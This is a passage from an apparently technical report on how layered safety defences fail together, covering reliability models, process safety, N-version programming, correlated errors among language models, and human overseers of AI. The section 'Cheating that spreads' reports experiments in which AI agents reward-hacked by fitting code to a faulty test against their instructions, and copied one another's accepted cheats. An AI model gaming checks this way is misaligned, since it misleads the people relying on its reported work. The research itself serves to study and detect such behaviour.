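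The same reasoning applies to identical hardware, with operating environments in place of software inputs. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) attributes a similar result for hardware to an engineer named Hughes in 1987. Littlewood gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the extreme case, every pump fails in one environment in ten and none fails in the rest. Both pumps then fail together 10% of the time, which is as often as either fails individually.

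### Layers with different weaknesses

The obvious remedy is to build the layers differently, so that what is hard for one is easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Layers A and B now have separate difficulty functions, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both miss) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

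The covariance is positive if the same encounters tend to be hard for both layers. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the layers fail together less often than the product rule predicts.

For the shuttle, suppose layer A is a camera detector and layer B is a radar monitor. Each still misses half of the 1% of encounters that are hard for it, and one in a thousand of the rest. The chance that both miss depends heavily on how many encounters are hard for both. If none are, the chance is 0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.000011.

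| Share of each layer's hard encounters that are also hard for the other | Chance that both miss | Compared with the product rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000011 | About a third |
| 1 in 100 | 0.000036 | The same |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00026 | 7 times worse |
| All | 0.0025 | 70 times worse |

An overlap of one in a hundred is enough to remove the whole advantage over the product rule. The parked van that hides a child from both cameras and radar could easily account for that much. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, sensors using different physical principles are less likely to break down together, but this benefit doesn't extend to mistakes in the software that processes their signals. Both teams might assume, for instance, that pedestrians are upright, and neither system would then detect someone lying on the path.

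Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment on redundant software, and a negative one in data from another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues considered the second case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

Diversity can still help when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally reliable on average, a layer from each will on average do at least as well as two layers from one of them, provided either layer can act alone. But the methods may not be equally reliable. A radar monitor that missed 60% of the people who are hard for cameras to detect would be a worse second layer than another camera detector that missed 50% of them, however different the radar's other mistakes were.

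Both models are hard to fill with real numbers. To measure difficulty, a project would have to commission many versions of each detector and run them all on the same encounters, but real projects have two or three versions at most. The formulas also describe the average pair, and a particular pair can be far from average. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with four possible programs and five possible demands, in which the average pair fails on 0.37% of demands. Two of the programs fail on exactly the same demands, so pairing them gains nothing, while another two never fail together.

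The models therefore show why nobody should assume that defences fail independently, but they don't supply a figure for the probability that defences fail together. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure the reliability of the combined system. To be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand, developers need about 4,600 representative demands without a failure, and for one in ten thousand they need about 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

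Testing each class of encounter separately can give a more modest guarantee. In any class, two layers can't both fail more often than the better one fails. If tests show that the radar misses at most one person in a thousand in low sun, and that the cameras miss at most one in a thousand everywhere else, then the pair misses at most one in a thousand overall, whatever the dependence between them. That is about six times better than either layer alone, but the testers have to know which classes matter.

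Measurements also go out of date when developers retrain a layer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a vehicle with a learned controller and a safety monitor. Further training of the controller sometimes made the monitor less effective, and a training step could reduce the vehicle's overall safety even when it improved the controller.

### The beta factor

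Engineers who need a number usually take a shortcut. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its partners. If each of two alike layers fails with probability *p*, the usual approximation for the pair is:

P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both layers fail is about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 given by the product rule. Almost all of that probability comes from the term β*p*. In the simplest version of the method, a shared cause disables every layer at once, so adding a third layer would still leave the probability of total failure at about 0.001.

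The method assumes that one number, β, can represent every shared cause. It is estimated from failure records, or by judgement where records are thin. Littlewood cites hardware data with β between 0.07 and 0.4, and a calculation for a system in which two of three components must work. For the system to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, each component could fail up to 18 times in a thousand if failures were independent, but only 5 times in a thousand after a realistic allowance for shared causes.

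Later records suggest that engineers had been using values that were too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with operating staff. They proposed values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. The largest increase was for fire dampers, from 5% to 20%. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures while others had a great many. An industry average may therefore be badly wrong for a particular site, and Hauge and colleagues supply checklists for adjusting it to local conditions such as corrosion, maintenance routines and staff training.

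The US nuclear industry has more data. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* draw on event and equipment failure reports, and the 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. Ma reports in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models related to the beta factor. These models have separate parameters for the failure of two, three or more components, so they can represent a shared cause that disables only some of them.

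Analysts still have to decide which components belong in the same group. The choice matters because the calculation includes no shared failures between components in different groups. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, generally excludes from a group any components different enough to need their own failure data, but warns that components from different manufacturers may have the same design.

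Littlewood also questions whether β stays constant as components improve. Better testing might remove the faults peculiar to each layer and leave the shared ones, which would raise β. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compared single programs with groups of three that vote. In one set of data the advantage of voting tended to grow as the programs became more reliable, and in another it tended to shrink. A β estimated from less reliable components may therefore be wrong for more reliable ones.

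No handbook gives a β for the shuttle. The two similar detectors in the earlier example would need a β of about 0.4, so a developer who used 0.05 from an old table of valve data would underestimate their joint failures by a factor of about eight.

### Counting layers in process safety

Chemical and fuel companies often deal with dependence by deciding which layers they may count. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) takes the frequency of an event that could lead to an accident and multiplies it by each layer's probability of failure on demand. HSL (2016), the laboratory of the British regulator HSE, calls the result a "mitigated event frequency", which the analyst compares with a target.

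Suppose the level gauge on a fuel tank sticks once every ten years, and the tank keeps filling when it does. An operator who hears a high-level alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

This is the product rule again, and the conditions for counting a layer are meant to justify its use. The layer must be able to prevent the accident by itself, and it must be independent of the event that starts the sequence and of every other layer in the calculation. It must also be possible to check by inspection and testing that the layer performs as well as the analyst claims. If the alarm uses the same gauge that has stuck, it will not sound as the tank fills, so the analyst cannot count it. The calculated overflow frequency then rises to once in 1,000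 years.

After an overfilled petrol tank led to the explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005, HSE took an interest in how well companies applied these rules. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined studies of overfilling for HSE. Concerns about the industry's studies included the quality of their data and inconsistent treatment of dependencies between initiating events and layers.

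The inputs are the frequency of the initiating event and a failure probability for each layer, usually taken from site records, generic tables or the analysts' judgement. On the shuttle, the initiating event would be that the driving software misses a pedestrian. An analyst would not count the remote supervisor, who relies on the same cameras, so only the collision monitor would count, giving a result of one in ten thousand. This understates the protection from the supervisor, who will sometimes spot people the software missed. It may also overstate the protection from the monitor, because a layer that passes the independence test gets full credit even though the parked van can still defeat it along with the cameras.

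### A simple channel that may be perfect

A different approach avoids the problem of difficulty, at least for some systems. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and is expected to fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple that it might have no design faults, and they call such a channel "possibly perfect".

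The idea came from Sizewell B. The reactor's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to argue convincingly that it contains no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so someone might plausibly argue that it is free of faults.

Let *p*_A be the chance that A fails on a demand and *p*_B the chance that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance that the system fails is then at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

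Multiplying the probabilities, as in the product rule, is legitimate here. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but it can't change whether B's design has a fault, because that is the same for every demand.

Some dependence returns because nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore assign a probability *C* to something common to both having gone wrong, and assume that the system will then fail. This gives a bound of approximately *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B.

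The method would suit a speed limiter on the shuttle. The driving software is supposed to keep the shuttle below 20 km/h, and the limiter, a separate device, cuts the motor and applies the brakes if the wheels turn too fast. Suppose the software lets the speed creep up on one descent in a thousand, and the assessors estimate a one in a hundred chance that the limiter has any design fault. With *C* at one in 100,000, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00002. Littlewood and Rushby use the same three values in their example and consider them plausible and conservative for a well-designed system.

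Realistic random testing can support a value of *p*_A down to about one in ten thousand. Assessors judge *p*_B from mathematical proofs, close scrutiny of the design and tests without a single failure. Littlewood and Rushby think values between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand are credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. For *C* they borrow from British nuclear practice, where the lowest recommended probability for common-cause faults is one in 100,000. When *p*_A and *p*_B are small, *C* largely determines the bound. If both were one in ten thousand, their product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000.

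This argument doesn't apply to the shuttle's collision monitor, which misses one pedestrian in a hundred, because a single failure due to its design disproves perfection. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that it makes no practical difference. One in a hundred is far too high for that as well. The method works best when engineers can express the danger as a simple limit on speed, pressure or temperature.

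### What extra layers cost

Any layer that can stop the shuttle can also stop it when there is no hazard. Littlewood and Rushby show that these false alarms matter more than they might seem to, because they can happen at any moment, whereas the risk from missed hazards depends on how often hazards arise, and hazards are rare.

Suppose someone steps into the shuttle's path once every 1,000 hours, and the collision monitor brakes unnecessarily once every 100 hours. In 100,000 hours of driving there are 100 real encounters, and the software misses one. The monitor is needed for that one pedestrian, but over the same period it also makes 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops, each a risk to standing passengers.

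Requiring layers to agree reduces false alarms but also reduces protection. If any one of three similar camera detectors from the earlier example can stop the shuttle, it fails to brake for about 0.00125 of pedestrians. If two of the three must agree, it fails to brake for about 0.005, only slightly better than the 0.006 for a single detector. On encounters that more than half of such detectors would miss, a majority vote is more likely to fail than a single detector.

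Another way to limit false alarms is to let one layer overrule another. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 that lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers were responsible for moving fuel between tanks, but the one the system had judged healthier could not send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer suppressed its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

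Extra layers also take effort and can interfere with other defences. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of several airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues report that separate versions would have required Boeing to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which would have affected every version.

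People may also rely on a new layer and become less careful. Suppose the shuttle's supervisor misses one in a hundred of the pedestrians that the software misses. The developer adds a collision monitor that also misses one in a hundred of them, but the supervisor relaxes and starts to miss one in ten. If the two fail independently, together they miss one in a thousand, which is a tenfold improvement where the developer expected a hundredfold one. If the monitor misses one in five, together they miss one in fifty, and the shuttle is less safe than it was without the monitor.

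## Experiments on redundant software and AI models

Software is well suited to measuring how often separate defences fail together, because researchers can run many programs on the same million inputs and record every failure. Most of the early work concerns N-version programming, in which separate programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

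### The launch interceptor experiment

By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used pairs of programs for signalling. Engineers widely assumed that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, reported the first rigorous test of this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

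Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 yes-or-no results.

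Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The cases were different for each program, so that a common test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong.

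The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*

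To test whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail together if their failures were independent. The observed count was 100.5 standard deviations above the expected count. A gap of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some pairs of versions failed together far more often than the overall figures suggest. In a million cases, version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. The product rule predicts 0.3 shared failures, but version 20 failed on all 323 cases where version 8 failed.

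Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which were shared by two or more programs. Some of the others were simple slips, such as forgetting to set a function's result on one path through the code. The shared faults were mostly subtler misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. This omission made one program fail 37 times and another 231 times, including every time the first one failed.

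Programs that share a mistake do not always fail together, though. The cosine mistake made programs fail together on only eight cases. Seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs also sometimes made both fail on the same input.

### The critics

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it had used classroom programmers, a casual programming process, a small problem and too little testing, and that their own more disciplined experiments had found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

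Knight and Leveson's reply to the claim of conflicting results is convincing. In the main UCLA study, which produced six programs, the critics reported one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and another pair among the few found later. The critics had counted faults in the code, and Knight and Leveson could find no published test of whether the programs failed on the same inputs. NASA later led a project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. The researchers, who included one of the critics, John Kelly, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

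UCLA's stricter process may even have reduced diversity. Its specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms in detail, whereas the one for the 1986 experiment was six pages and left the algorithms to the programmers.

The objections about students and scale are harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications, and that programs of a few hundred lines don't represent the faults that arise between the parts of a large system. They noted that the faults of a participant with over ten years of professional experience correlated with those of a student with no such experience, but this evidence comes from only one experienced programmer.

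Another objection concerned the definition of failure. If three programs give three different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has still failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but the Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed, and a campus shuttle could stop. For such systems, the danger is that the programs agree on the same wrong answer, which always happens when they are wrong together on a yes-or-no question.

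### What voting gained

Majority voting reduced failures even though the programs did not fail independently. Using the 1986 data, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a single program failed on average about 698 times in a million cases, while three programs taking a majority vote failed about 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

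The NASA programs gave less consistent results. Researchers ran the same 20 programs in six simulated conditions, some with failed sensors. Voting reduced failures about twofold in one condition and 64-fold in another. A benefit measured in one condition therefore may not carry over to the same software in another, let alone to a different vehicle.

### Programs written by AI

AI coding agents, which are language models equipped to write, run and correct code, have made it cheap to produce several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students, using the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million cases.

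More than half of the 48 AI-written programs never failed. At least two failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of about 4 is lower than the ratio of 10 in 1986, but it doesn't show that the AI-written programs were more diverse, because the ratio depends heavily on which programs the researchers pool. Among the 13 written in Pascal, there were 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than 3 expected, a ratio of 155.

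The most common mistake was geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, the circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains them and is much smaller. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages, written by agents from several companies.

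Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed, but the others averaged about 416 failures each. Voting tended to remove the shared mistake completely or leave it almost untouched, depending on how many members of the group had made it.

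*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models, several of them small or fairly old, wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. After the researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, a single program passed every remaining test 88% of the time on average. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%, achieving 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made little difference, and no combination beat the best single model.

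The programs failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most had the same logical flaw, so testers who compared only the failures would have overestimated the programs' diversity.

### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

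A larger panel does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but it was often outvoted.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether the first implied the second. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). With nine judges and φ = 0.39, this is about 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent voting,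 which allowed for some items being harder than others. However, the "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people on often ambiguous sentences, so some of the shared errors may come from the models interpreting those sentences in the same way.

Measuring models in pairs can also give the wrong answer for a larger group. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but the underlying point is mathematical. Suppose a shuttle meets four equally common kinds of encounter, and each of its three layers fails on two of them:

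| | Layer A fails on | Layer B fails on | Layer C fails on | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 25% of encounters |
| Second design | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | Never |

In both designs, any two layers fail together on exactly a quarter of encounters, as they would if their failures were independent. Testing the layers in pairs could not distinguish the designs, so the developer has to test all three together.

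### Cheating that spreads

The models in these experiments worked separately, but when AI agents can see one another's work, one agent's failure can cause another's. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified.

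When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents shown this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents not shown it.

Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The record may have both suggested that cheating was allowed and shown agents how to do it.

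Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but their effect depended on timing. In a smaller team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it.

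The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The cheating largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use, but the experiments show that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

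### Using one AI to check another

One of Vaid's experiments included an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. A checker can evidently share a model with the system it checks and still work well, at least when it has a different job and can recognise the fault. But rejecting the cheats did not end their influence. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated, even though nearly every copy was labelled "rejected". Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes research on whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record would stop the spread.

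A model is less effective at checking another when it doesn't know the answer either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on the same true and false claims. After each model's threshold was adjusted so that it didn't say yes too often, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, compared with 9.3% if their errors had been independent. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal activity reduced the share of false claims accepted by both to 9.1%, almost entirely because they were more accurate. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers.

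Pairing these classifiers with models from different families changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point, and did not always reduce it. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Nogueira and colleagues found a clear benefit from mixing models, but they compared it with using the same model repeatedly. Replacing a second copy of a model with a different model is probably worthwhile, but the fact that another company made the new model is weak evidence that it will catch the first one's mistakes.

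Suppose a hospital uses one model to read chest X-rays and another to check the results. It can't use the error rates from exam questions and programming contests to estimate how many tumours both models will miss. It has to run both on scans from its own patients with confirmed diagnoses, including enough difficult scans. After deployment, doctors who review only the scans on which the models disagree will never see the shared mistakes, so they also need to check a random sample of the scans on which the models agree.

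## Experiments on people as the last defence

When two models tend to make the same mistakes, a person can be added to check them. Many safety cases use a person as the last defence, such as a driver who takes over from the car, a remote supervisor who stops the shuttle, or a doctor who reviews the AI's diagnosis. To count that person as a layer, the safety case's author needs to know how often people fail when the machine has already failed, which can be much more often than they fail in general. Cases that are hard for the machine may also be hard for people, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for pairs of programs. The person also usually knows what the machine has decided, which can change what they look for.

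### Automation bias and fading attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, including its mistakes, without checking it properly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential explanation by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed the bias to how people allocate attention. Checking takes effort, and if the system is nearly always right, that effort nearly always turns out to be unnecessary. People with other work to do therefore check less, especially when busy.

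Attention also declines when people watch for something that rarely happens. Norman Mackworth (1948) studied this for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer tick round a dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour and about one in four in the second. Some psychologists think the decline occurs because sustained watching uses up a limited mental capacity, while others think monotony lets the mind wander.

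People also miss more when they expect to find little. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A better machine makes errors rarer, so the person checking it may miss a larger share of those that remain.

### Radiologists with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

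| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these scans wrong. The comparison is with right advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from right advice helping the radiologists.

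In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these scans slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole drop, so some readers probably saw the suspicious area and decided that it was harmless.

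The readers coped better with false alarms. Working alone, they cleared only 21% of the healthy scans that the AI had wrongly flagged, so these scans were already hard for people. With the AI's prompts on the screen, they cleared 39%. A person may therefore be a reasonable check on a machine's false alarms but a poor check on its misses.

AI support can also direct people's attention to the right places. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately and spent longer looking at the areas that contained lesions when they had AI support.

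People don't always trust machines more than colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. Their odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. They were still a weak defence against missed cancers. Across both kinds of first reading, they caught 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader missed and dismissed 13 the first reader found.

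### Doctors with advice from language models

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that combines a language model with cited sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's mistakes, so the published counts show how well the physicians protected against errors the system really made.

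| | CORA right (644 answers) | CORA wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| Physician correct afterwards | 90% | 34% |

The physicians alone were wrong 29% of the time. If their errors had been independent of CORA's, both would have been wrong about 3.7% of the time. Even before the physicians saw CORA's answer, both were wrong 6.0% of the time, because the same questions tended to be hard for both. After they saw it, the figure rose to 8.3%, because some physicians abandoned correct answers. CORA made the physicians more accurate overall, but they failed as a defence against its mistakes two times in three.

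Citations made wrong answers more persuasive. When physicians' initial answers were right and CORA's were wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to think a citation supported CORA.

A randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* tested how deliberate errors in ChatGPT's suggestions affected physicians' diagnostic reasoning. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave one group sound suggestions and the other suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% consulted it. Those exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. KAUST's *Can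 AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) reports a drop of 14 percentage points.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

There is less evidence from ordinary practice, but it is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison did not measure how many of its mistakes they caught.

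### Drivers who have to take over

Drivers have seconds to correct a mistake. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that a takeover took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety case because some drivers take far longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from the automation when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and up to 29 seconds when they had been reading.

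In these experiments the car signalled when the driver should take over. Drivers who supervise an assistance system often get no such signal, because the system has not detected the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people each supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour before it failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one of them hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but these 21 apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle. Their failure is harder to prevent than that of the test operator in Tempe, Arizona, who was not watching the road before a fatal crash in 2018.

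### One supervisor for several vehicles

Researchers have studied remote supervision of road vehicles much less than takeovers by drivers. Work on robots gives a simple upper limit on how many one person can supervise. If each robot can run for a time *N* without help and then needs a person for a time *I*, the limit is *N*/*I* + 1. One person could therefore supervise at most ten campus shuttles if each ran for nine minutes and then needed one minute of help.

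That limit leaves no safety margin. Even with six shuttles, each needing help at random 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that the supervisor is already helping another shuttle when one needs attention. The timing won't be random, either, because snow or an open day can make all six shuttles need help at once, which is a common-cause failure of the supervision.

The formula also covers only help that the shuttle requests. A shuttle stopped behind a delivery van can call the supervisor and wait safely. But software that has missed a pedestrian will not send an alert about them, and a supervisor who divides attention equally among six feeds will be watching the right one only a sixth of the time. The video link also adds delay. A remote supervisor may therefore be a good layer against stranded shuttles but a very weak one against collisions.

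### Europe's dispute over Tesla's supervised system

In 2026 European regulators had to decide how much to rely on a supervising driver for safety. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" steers the car on city streets and motorways while the driver watches. According to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April after more than 1.6 million kilometres of testing, then sought approval across the EU.

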